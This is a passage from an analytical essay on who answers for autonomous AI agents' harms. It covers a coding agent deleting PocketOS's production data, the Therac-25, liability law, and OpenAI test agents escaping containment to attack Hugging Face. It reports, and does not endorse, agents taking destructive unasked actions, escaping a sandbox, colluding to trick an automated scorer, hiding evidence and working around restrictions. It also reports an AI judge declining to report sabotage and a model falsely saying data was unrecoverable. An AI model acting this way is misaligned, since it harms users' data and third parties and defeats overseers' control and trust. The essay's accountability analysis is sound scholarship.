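The best case for this begins with companies, which courts order to pay every day even though a company cannot suffer any more than an agent can. If the law required each agent to join a public register and hold its own money or insurance, a victim could claim against the agent without finding its owner or proving whether the owner, the developer or the model's provider was at fault. Maritime law has long allowed something similar, since a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim even if the owner stays away. The arrangement would also cover an agent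 that keeps running after its owner has died or lost interest. Some people add a moral argument that we may owe consideration to anything that behaves enough like the beings we already care about. Schiavi mentions this argument but does not accept it.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant opposed the idea in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), warning that people would use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability. An owner could give risky work to an agent with almost no money, keep the profits, and leave anyone the agent harmed with almost nothing to recover. Schiavi calls this "responsibility laundering" because it turns "the bot did it" from an excuse into a legal defence.

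Defenders can reply that people abuse companies in the same way, and that the law responds by requiring minimum funds and insurance and, in extreme cases, by making orders against the owners. This is a fair answer to the worry about empty accounts, but an agent is a much less stable defendant than a company because its owner can copy it, rewrite its personality file or delete it in a moment. Shambaugh told Weiss that an agent with a different core personality would be a different entity. If so, it is unclear which one should pay for what the earlier one did.

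The case for personhood also rests almost entirely on the register and the insurance, and a legislature could require both while leaving the owner liable. When the owner can be found, personhood would mainly add a limit on what the owner can lose, which benefits the owner and not the victims. Personhood would be more useful when an agent no longer has an owner, but there are other ways to compensate those victims. British motor insurers, for example, jointly fund compensation for people injured by drivers who can't be traced.

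None of this would have reached MJ Rathbun's operator, who could have ignored a register as easily as any other rule. If the law had automatically made every agent a legal person, Shambaugh could have sued MJ Rathbun, but the agent owned nothing as far as anyone knows, and its operator could still have stayed anonymous.

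## A deleted company database: following the chain through firms, contracts and law

When a coding agent deleted his company's data in April 2026, Jer Crane knew which firms had supplied every part of the agent, and within ten minutes he was complaining publicly to one of them. Scott Shambaugh, by contrast, never learned who ran the agent that attacked him. Crane's case shows how well an accountability chain works when everyone in it is known.

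### Nine seconds on a Friday

Crane founded PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April, the company's agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, where programmers try out changes before customers see them. PocketOS kept its data with the cloud provider Railway.

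Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what happened:

1. The agent ran into a problem with login details in the staging environment.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a block of storage on Railway's servers. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token, a kind of password that programs use, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
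4. It sent Railway a one-line command, and Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the live customer data, and the backups stored with it disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could still reach was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who came to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

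Once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in touch with Crane, the company's staff restored the data within 30 minutes, according to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026). By then the outage had lasted more than 30 hours.

Crane had contacted lawyers before he published his account, so he had a reason to stress other firms' mistakes. But Railway confirms his account of the command, the token and the lack of any instruction to delete. Crane also showed his rules for the agent and the log of its session to the software company ServiceNow, which sells controls for AI agents.

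### What each company did

| Link | What it had decided | What it could have done | What it said in the following days | Cost reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, developer of the model | To sell a model that can run commands | Train it better not to delete things unasked | Nothing that reporters could find | None |
| Cursor, maker of the coding tool | To let the agent send commands to outside services | Block destructive commands until a person approves | Nothing that reporters could find | None |
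| Railway, cloud provider | To delete at once when a program asks | Delay the deletion, as it did on its website | Admitted the flaw and fixed it | Recovery work and bad publicity |
| PocketOS, deployer and operator | To run the agent where it could find a powerful token | Use a narrower token and keep a recent backup elsewhere | Blamed Cursor and Railway | An outage and days of repair work |
| Car rental firms, customers | To rely on PocketOS for their bookings | Keep their own copy | Little in public | A Saturday of emergency work |

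The clearest failure is that Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made on its website, but not one made through its API, the channel meant for programs. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a customer called antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong production volume with the same API command. A Railway employee replied that the API bypassed the safeguard and that the deletion was permanent. On Thompson's view of executives, Railway's managers did not need to foresee that the next mistake would come from an AI agent to be responsible for it.

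Crane wrote that every Railway token gives complete power over a customer's data. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed and that PocketOS's token was the broadest kind. But he admits that Railway did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

PocketOS was at fault too. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reports that people online largely blamed Crane. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, although Crane says the warning was buried. American Legal Blogger (2026) adds that nobody had set up the agent to require approval before irreversible commands, perhaps out of over-reliance on it. There had also been a well-known precedent. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, describes how Replit's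 agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production database after he had told it not to touch anything, then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

Crane replies that he had followed the industry's advice. He had bought the most capable model and written explicit safety rules, including one, in capitals, against guessing. Cursor had advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying live systems, and customers can reasonably expect an advertised safeguard to work. However, Crane also lists earlier cases in which Cursor's agent ignored users' instructions, including a bug that a Cursor employee acknowledged in December 2025. These cases count heavily against Cursor, but they also count against Crane if he knew of them before April.

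ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* goes too far in arguing that the architecture was to blame and that the model "didn't fail". Better safeguards would have contained the mistake, but a model still makes a mistake when it deletes data unasked and against written rules. Crane put off the question of the model developer's responsibility, and Anthropic's part in the incident has been examined least.

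### The Therac-25

In 1996, decades before coding agents, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) designed and made to treat patients with either X-rays or electrons. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what went wrong.

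On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and switched on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, along with a reading that indicated an underdose. The machine often paused for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to continue. The video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so she could not see or hear the patient, who was already trying to get up from the table. He died five months later. His doctor had prescribed 180 rads, but simulations after the accident suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000.

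AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the fault, and reportedly said it was impossible for the Therac-25 to overdose anyone. The centre began using it again on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose.

The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the error, which happened only when someone corrected the entry quickly. The software could treat the entry as complete while the operator was still changing it, which left parts of the machine with settings that did not match. AECL could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained how fast its engineer had to type.

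### Four barriers

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, finds that her four barriers all still apply to systems that learn from data. PocketOS ran into each of them to some degree.

Nissenbaum's first barrier is the problem of many hands. She found it inside companies, where no one makes all the decisions, and among the teams that write different parts of a program. It also arises when programs depend on each other, and when a fault could lie in either the software or the hardware. AECL adapted the Therac-25's software from one earlier machine and borrowed parts from another, which it had developed with a second company. Cooper and colleagues add that developers now build on general models that other companies have trained, so each component may itself be the work of many hands. They still think tracing harm through such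 components is a solvable technical problem.

The PocketOS case supports their optimism about tracing. The companies were easy to identify, though one news report mistakenly described Cursor as Railway's product. Dividing the responsibility is harder, because the loss required several mistakes at once. The data would have survived if the model had asked first, if Cursor had blocked the command, if PocketOS had locked the token away, or if Railway had delayed the deletion. On Kiener's account, each of these firms is therefore answerable for the whole loss, and none can excuse itself by pointing to the others.

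The second barrier is the habit of treating bugs as natural hazards. Nissenbaum complained that people accept them as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". Leveson and Turner agree that almost any complex program can misbehave, but they conclude that AECL's basic mistake was to build a machine whose safety depended on its software. The older Therac-20 contained the same bug, but separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug only blew fuses.

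Railway's 48-hour delay serves the same purpose as those circuits. If the agent's command had gone through a channel with the delay, its bad guess would have been only a nuisance. Cooper and colleagues warn that excuses about bugs sound more plausible for learned models, because some errors are normal in any statistical system. Abdelwahab comes close to such an excuse when he writes that a next-word predictor "is going to do what a next word predictor does". But if mistakes are certain, companies have more reason to prepare for them.

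Nissenbaum's third barrier is using the computer as a scapegoat. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet causes the death but has no intentions. The Therac-25 is a poor example, because AECL defended its machine. After a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns, AECL wrote that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused them. The hospital staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes.

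PocketOS is a better example, because the agent appeared to accept the blame. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it wrote "I violated every principle I was given", and he presented its answer as a written confession. But ServiceNow points out that a model can generate a fluent explanation unrelated to what caused its behaviour. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that agents sometimes produce whatever will please the user. The session log is better evidence, because it records which files the agent opened and which commands it sent.

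To his credit, Crane did not blame only the agent. Railway's chief executive called it a "rogue customer AI", which blames the AI and identifies it as the customer's. Cooper and colleagues describe a similar tactic, in which a manufacturer scapegoats "the human user" of a product after failing to make its proper use clear. They cite Tesla's response to Autopilot accidents. Railway's statement was more honest than that, since it also admitted that the old API command lacked the delay.

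The fourth barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies firmly defend their property rights while their licences disclaim responsibility for harm, and some also cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. AECL did pay settlements, but a victim who settles may get little besides money. *Fatal Dose* reports that Katie Yarborough, the first victim, lost the use of her left arm and sued in October 1985. Her lawyer got little information from AECL, which settled when he moved to question its employees in person.

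Her lawsuit did not protect the next patients either. After the first overdose in Tyler, five months later, Hager asked AECL whether it knew of any others, and by his account the company said no. AECL later said it had learned of Yarborough's suit only at about that time, but Leveson and Turner point out that it must already have known of two other incidents.

### What autonomy added

The Therac-25 was not an autonomous agent, and the customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April did not mention using one. Comparing these cases with PocketOS can therefore show what autonomy adds.

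One difference is that nobody at PocketOS had decided to delete anything. The earlier customer meant to remove a volume, chose the wrong one and could say so. Abdelwahab writes that a person who types a command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. A careless person's mistakes also tend to stay close to the task. A programmer with a login problem in a test system would be unlikely to search unrelated files for a password and use it on storage he did not understand. PocketOS had in effect relied on nobody looking in that file, which is poor protection against a program that can search every file it has access to.

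Agents also leave people less time to intervene. ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, reports that Crane was monitoring the agent when it deleted the data but could do nothing. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, or more than 400 a second. Shneiderman's advice to let operators watch and intervene cannot work at that speed unless something makes the agent wait.

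So autonomy made the loss more likely and harder to stop, but it is less clear that it made anyone harder to hold responsible. If an employee had typed the command, he would probably have received much of the criticism, and Railway's lack of a delay might have received less attention. With no person at the controls, attention went to the companies, as it did with Waymo's taxis. The case strongly supports the premise that people control less of what an autonomous agent does, but it does not show that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the result.

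The case also gives some support to the argument from abdicated judgement, though in an unusual form. Crane had not handed over the decision to delete his data, and he had written a rule against it. But he relied on written rules where he needed a barrier that the agent could not cross. He told ABC News afterwards, "I thought we were protected". He should have checked that judgement by asking what the agent could do if it ignored every instruction.

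### Who has to pay

Suppose a rental firm lost $3,000 of business that Saturday. Its obvious claim is against PocketOS, because the two have a contract. Software contracts often limit what the supplier owes, and this one might set the limit at three months' fees, or $600. The rental firm would then bear the other $2,400 itself, however careless anyone had been.

PocketOS could try to recover its own losses from Railway and Cursor, whose terms may contain similar limits on liability. Courts usually award losses that both sides could have expected when they made the contract. PocketOS could probably meet that test, because a company that stores business data knows that its customers will lose money if the data disappears. The limit on liability is a bigger obstacle. Many American courts refuse to enforce one against a company that did harm deliberately, and some also refuse in cases of gross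 negligence. PocketOS could argue that Railway was grossly negligent in leaving the API without a delay after the first customer's report, and Railway could reply that it had warned everyone in its documentation.

The rental firm has no contract with Railway, Cursor or Anthropic, so it would probably have to sue them for negligence. Another obstacle is that American courts are reluctant to compensate someone for purely financial losses if they suffered no injury or property damage. In 2019, California's Supreme Court refused such a claim from businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles. It reasoned in part that there would be no clear place to draw the line, since almost any large accident costs distant strangers money. The rental firm's loss could also be treated as purely financial, because its cars were undamaged and its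 missing records were in someone else's database.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If California law applied, this rule would cover Anthropic, Cursor and PocketOS. Railway neither made nor used the agent, so it could still argue that the command came from someone else's agent.

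The law expressly lets defendants dispute causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. A developer cannot argue that the agent did it by itself, but can still argue that nobody could have expected an agent to do this. The two defences are closely related, because an agent's actions are mostly hard to foresee when it chooses its own steps. The second defence gets weaker with every published incident. After the Replit case, it would have been difficult to argue that nobody expected a coding agent to delete a live database.

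In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the Canadian tribunal reached a similar result without a special statute. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the airline responsible for everything on it. The passenger's loss was purely financial, but he could recover it under one of the recognised exceptions because he had reasonably relied on a careless false statement. The rental firms could not easily use the same exception, since the agent deleted their records without making any statement to them. The decision also does not bind other courts.

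The European Union's new Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defective software, but it came too late for PocketOS. It would not have helped anyway, because it excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes. If a coding agent wiped a family's photographs, the family might recover the cost of restoring them. A rental firm that lost its bookings would get nothing under the directive, and neither would a tourist whose only loss was paying more for a car elsewhere.

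In 2022, the European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters most for people who cannot find out why a system harmed them, such as a job applicant rejected by an opaque program. It matters less in the PocketOS case, where the cause was clear within minutes.

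The four rules treat the main open questions differently:

| Rule | Foreseeability | Purely financial loss | Contract terms that limit liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | Part of whether the airline took reasonable care | Recoverable after a careless false statement | Untested, because the airline did not supply the terms it relied on |
| AB 316 | Defendants can still dispute it | Left to existing law | Left to existing law |
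| Product Liability Directive | A manufacturer may escape if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time | Not covered on its own | Cannot reduce what the victim is owed |
| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Left to national law | Left to national law | Not addressed, as it concerned claims outside contract |

Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for harms to which many parties contribute, imposed on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. In the PocketOS case, that was arguably Railway, which protected all its customers by changing one command. A law that made only the developers of AI agents strictly liable would not have covered Railway.

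Without such a rule, most of the burden stays with the people at the bottom of the chain. An August 2026 essay on AIhub extends Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone to cover work as well as blame. It argues that people constantly correct automated systems' mistakes, and the systems then get credit for being reliable. The rental clerks who rebuilt their bookings by hand did this kind of work. Neither Crane nor Railway mentions any payment for it.

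### Who has to explain

A court can decide who pays without establishing who deserves blame. Even if it finds a company negligent, it may not determine which employee was careless. Payment also does not give the victim an explanation. Coeckelbergh (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* that AI decisions should be explainable because people owe answers to those the decisions affect.

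Lawsuits can produce explanations, because each side may have to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The new Product Liability Directive also lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once the victim has a plausible case. But a defendant can often end this process by settling, as AECL did with Yarborough. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that no authority officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, and that she and Turner had to work from publicly available documents.

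Within four days of the PocketOS deletion, Railway had described the missing delay, admitted that its tokens were confusing and listed what it had changed. This was more than the Pentagon had told the public about Minab after nine months. But Railway chose what to disclose, and no forum in Bovens's sense could question it further or impose a penalty. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when the data came back (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Crane therefore had Railway's explanation of why the command worked, but no explanation from Cursor of why its guardrails had failed to stop it, or from Anthropic of why the model had broken its rules.

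Crane seems to have received an explanation more because of publicity than because of any legal duty. His post had more than 6.8 million views by 29 April, and Railway changed the command within days. When the earlier customer reported a loss from the same command, an employee replied that the deletion was permanent and asked for no more duplicate threads. Later, docrocket-mad (2026), in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, cited Railway's blog post when asking the company to search its emergency backups, as it had for PocketOS.

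Most small firms cannot count on millions of people reading about their case. California already requires the makers of driverless cars to report system failures to a regulator. If cloud providers had a similar duty, a regulator would have learned of the 13 April deletion eleven days before an agent used the same API, and could have asked why the API had no delay.

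## Test agents that broke into other systems: when the developer is also the operator

Four companies had a part in the PocketOS deletion, and each could blame the others. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had developed the models, chosen the test and run it, so it was the developer, deployer and operator. The objection should be weakest in this case if it depends on confusion about who is responsible.

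### How the explanation came out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face announced in mid-July that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but that it did not know which model was behind the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. OpenAI had lowered their tendency to refuse hacking tasks and left off safeguards that it uses for released products. On 28 July it added that one of the models was a research prototype, which it had since deactivated, and that the agents had also used four accounts on other companies' services.

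For several days, Hugging Face was in much the same position as Scott Shambaugh. It had detailed records of what the agents had done, but the public did not know who was running them. Unlike the operator of Shambaugh's agent, OpenAI came forward under its own name.

It is less clear when OpenAI knew. OpenAI wrote in its July statement that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. California's lawyers say that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Both could be true if the team noticed something odd without realising how far the agents had gone. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reports that Hugging Face had shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

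### What the outside investigators could ask

Two employees of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

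In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the most common reason for the attack in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Other agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for shared equipment and login details. OpenAI's first statement had mentioned only the search for solutions, but hiding the solutions better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

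METR and Redwood took no payment, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts. But their agreement with the company covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. It excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and how well the company had investigated itself. The public therefore has an independent account of the agents' actions but must rely on OpenAI to learn what its staff did. Since only the staff can be blamed, the independent account leaves out much of what a forum in Bovens's sense would want to know. METR has since called for fuller investigations, which could take weeks or months. According to The Decoder, these would also establish which safeguards were active and whether the developer's planned remedies would work.

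### Was the attack foreseeable?

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

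According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and the company's cooperation with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In early December the case was less than three weeks old, and no court had tested the allegations.

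Pusateri's reply may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it helps California argue that the escape was foreseeable. If every major lab knows that its agents sometimes escape control, a careful developer should expect this. AB 316 would also prevent OpenAI from defending against a claim for harm by arguing that its AI acted autonomously.

A better defence is that the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. This might excuse OpenAI if responsibility requires foreseeing the exact event. The defence fails on Thompson's view, because OpenAI had isolated the agents to stop them from reaching other systems. OpenAI was also testing how well they could find and exploit flaws, so it could not safely assume that its own test environment had none.

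OpenAI will find it harder to defend the lack of effective monitoring. It had to let the models attempt attacks to measure their hacking ability, but it could still have watched them. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Uber had similarly switched off Volvo's emergency braking system before the crash in Tempe.

Even so, California does not need the incident to have been "entirely foreseeable". Few people would have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves through a message board. But Greenblatt notes that, according to a later OpenAI presentation, agents had used such boards in training since May. Either OpenAI knew about this before July and so had a warning, or it was not watching closely enough.

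California relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees remaining gaps in legal liability for what agents do, especially for model developers. The penalties could also be small. The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted one violation for each of the 700 agents, the total would be $3.5 million. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up the profits from unsafe practices, would probably matter more.

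Alabama issued a subpoena to OpenAI in August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). In September a public interest law group sued the company, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI said the suit was without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

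### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's test agents did far less damage, but the people affected waited longer to hear about it. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

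In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The police had good reason to complain even though nothing came of the tip. A detective who took it seriously might have questioned an innocent person, and Anthropic's explanation would have come two months too late to prevent that. Hugging Face noticed an attack by hundreds of agents, but a single false tip looks like any other crank message. When an agent does something small, the people affected depend almost entirely on the company to notice it and tell them.

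### What remains when the company is known

People at both companies decided what the agents could reach and how closely to watch them, so they can be asked to defend those decisions. Neither case is therefore the kind of responsibility gap Matthias described.

When one company develops, deploys and operates an agent, its answers are hard to check because it also holds most of the evidence. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane and Railway had separate records, and each had a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records, but those records could not show what OpenAI's staff had known or decided.

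A legal duty to notify victims promptly would help, and so would a duty to report escapes to a regulator. Both would need to come with a duty to monitor, because a company cannot report an escape it has not noticed.

The word "rogue" can also distract people from the company's decisions. Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory, in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), argues that saying the July model went rogue misplaces accountability. In his view, the system kept pursuing its assigned objective after its containment failed, and people had chosen both the objective and the containment.

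Given METR's findings, this description seems too generous to the agents. OpenAI had told them to solve hacking tasks, and many tried to trick the scorer instead. "Rogue" may therefore be a reasonable word for their behaviour, but it does not excuse OpenAI, which must still explain why it gave the agents hacking tools and did not watch them.

### A theorem about groups of people and agents

OpenAI ran all 700 agents, so everyone knew whom to ask without first working out what each agent had done. If the agents had belonged to fifty companies, and one company's agent had posted a method that the others' agents used, investigators would have needed records from all fifty. Each company could also have said that its own agents made little difference.

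Better records would make this easier. But Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that in some groups of people and AI agents, responsibility cannot be fully assigned however good the records are. They divide responsibility for an outcome into shares and propose four axioms:

- **Attributability:** only those who affected the chance of the outcome may have a share.
- **Foreseeability Bound:** nobody's share may be larger than the probability with which they could have foreseen that type of outcome when they acted.
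- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one party must have a share above some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 1.

Their measure of autonomy multiplies two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how much of the agent's behaviour falls outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. An agent that scores 0.8 on one and 0.9 on the other has an autonomy of 0.72.

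The proof concerns loops in which people and AI agents keep reacting to one another:

1. Take a loop of *n* members, including at least one person and one AI agent. Let *A* be the lowest autonomy score among its AI agents.
2. Under the model's assumptions, no member can foresee the loop's joint result with a probability above 1 − *A*.
3. By the Foreseeability Bound, no member's share can exceed 1 − *A*, so together they can bear at most *n*(1 − *A*).
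4. The proof considers a result that only members of the loop affect. By Attributability, nobody outside the loop can take a share of it.
5. By Completeness, the members' shares must add up to 1. This is impossible if *n*(1 − *A*) is less than 1, which happens when *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

The contradiction does not depend on Non-Vacuity. In a small example, a trader works with two trading agents. The trader adjusts a strategy in response to the agents, and they adjust to the trader. With three members, the threshold is two-thirds.

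| Lowest autonomy score | Largest share for any member | Largest total | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | None |
| 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.14 | None |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 61% |

If such a group loses a pension fund's money when the score is 0.70, a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that audits and oversight boards cannot fix this unless they also reduce the agents' autonomy. The theorem does not apply where there is no loop, for example when officials review an AI system's drafts and the system does not react to their decisions. It also would not cover the July attack as METR describes it, because the agents were reacting to one another and not to people.

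Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran the calculation on 3,000 simulated groups. They acknowledge that this checks only the model's consistency, not whether it fits real systems.

### The axiom to reject

A case without any AI shows the theorem's weakness. A man puts one bullet in a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at a stranger and kills her. He could foresee her death with a probability of one in six, so the Foreseeability Bound limits his share of the responsibility to a sixth. Nobody else contributed, so the other five-sixths belongs to no one. This result is absurd, and neither autonomy nor a loop causes it.

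Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that responsibility can always be fully assigned below their threshold. To prove this, they assume that the contributors' foresight adds up to at least 1, but in the revolver case it adds up to less.

A critic should therefore reject the Foreseeability Bound. Foresight matters to blame, but it does not limit a person's share. Once a risk is serious enough that people ought to guard against it, someone who takes it without good reason can be responsible for the whole result. The driver with epilepsy who injured a cyclist was responsible for the whole injury, although a seizure on that journey may have been unlikely.

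Completeness is also doubtful, since Kiener holds that each contributor can be answerable for the whole harm, which would make the shares add up to more than 1. But allowing totals above 1 would not remove the contradiction, because the Foreseeability Bound would still keep the total below 1. Dropping Completeness altogether would remove it, but would mean accepting that some responsibility belongs to nobody.

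Attributability is reasonable, but the model applies it too narrowly. The proof gives no share to the manager who set up the trading system because she is outside the loop, even though the loss would not have happened without her. If she could have foreseen a one-in-five chance of such a loss, she could take the missing tenth without breaking any of the four axioms.

The model also allows more autonomy in larger loops. The threshold rises from 0.5 for two members to 0.9 for ten, because each new member adds another share. This is odd, because adding people usually makes it harder to hold anyone to account, which is known as the problem of many hands.

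A more useful result is the limit on how much responsibility people can bear. The axioms allow AI agents to have shares too. In the trading example, with an autonomy score of 0.62, responsibility can be fully assigned, but the trader can bear at most 38% of it. The two machines have to bear the rest, and neither can compensate the pension fund.

### A system with nothing to lose

DeBardeleben argues that an AI system cannot be held to account as a person can, because it has nothing at stake. Sparrow had made a similar point about punishing machines after they kill. DeBardeleben is more concerned with what happens before an agent acts.

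DeBardeleben gives the example of a failed physics simulation. Whoever is told to fix it could loosen an error check so that the job finishes, which would hide a real problem. A scientist knows that this could damage her career if anyone found out. An AI agent might also expect to be found out, but it has no career to lose. Engineers can retrain it or shut it down, but he calls this engineering feedback rather than accountability. The consequences fall on the people and organisations around the agent, a mismatch he calls "accountability asymmetry".

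The July incident supports him. Some agents ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. The prospect of losing their job would discourage most employees from making this kind of sacrifice.

Giving agents something to lose could be risky. DeBardeleben warns that an agent with a strong interest in its own survival might resist being shut down or hide its mistakes. Something similar happened in July with a much weaker penalty. Agents that had seen an answer by cheating believed the scorer would disqualify them, and some tried to hide the evidence.

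An obvious objection is that we don't hold autopilots or medical devices to account either. We hold the companies responsible, and they have plenty to lose. DeBardeleben accepts much of this, but replies that a lawsuit after the event does not stop an agent from taking a bad shortcut. He argues that the company's fear of being sued has to lead it to restrict the agent before the agent acts. He recommends that the system proposing an action not be the only one to approve and audit it, and that agents have only the permissions they need.

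A second AI model may not be an independent check, though. DeBardeleben describes an Anthropic simulation in which an agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and the AI judge reviewing its work declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

He may also overestimate how well fear works on people. Rafaela Vasquez risked prosecution in Tempe and still looked at her phone. Agents' lack of fear is a reason to limit what they can do without review, but it does not show that they will behave worse than people in every job. A shop is responsible for its refund agent just as it is for a clerk, but if it gives both the same spending limit, it should remember that the agent, unlike the clerk, is not afraid of being sacked.

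## The 2025 proposal not to develop fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should not build the most autonomous kind of agent, systems "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". It accepts agents that leave people some control. Ben Shneiderman also wanted people to stay in control of their software, but he never asked for a general ban on autonomous machines. All four researchers behind the 2025 paper worked at Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's test agents broke into the following year.

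### A scale based on what the program controls

Mitchell and colleagues rank systems on five levels by how much of a program's operation the language model controls. The last column below gives an example of each level in a shop.

| Level | Who controls what | In a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | People control everything | The model summarises a complaint |
| Router | People decide how each function works, and the system decides when to use it | It sends the complaint to returns or to deliveries |
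| Tool call | People decide what the functions do, and the system decides how to carry them out | It fills in the refund form |
| Multi-step agent | People decide which functions exist, and the system decides which to use, when and how | It finds the order, pays the customer and decides when it has finished |
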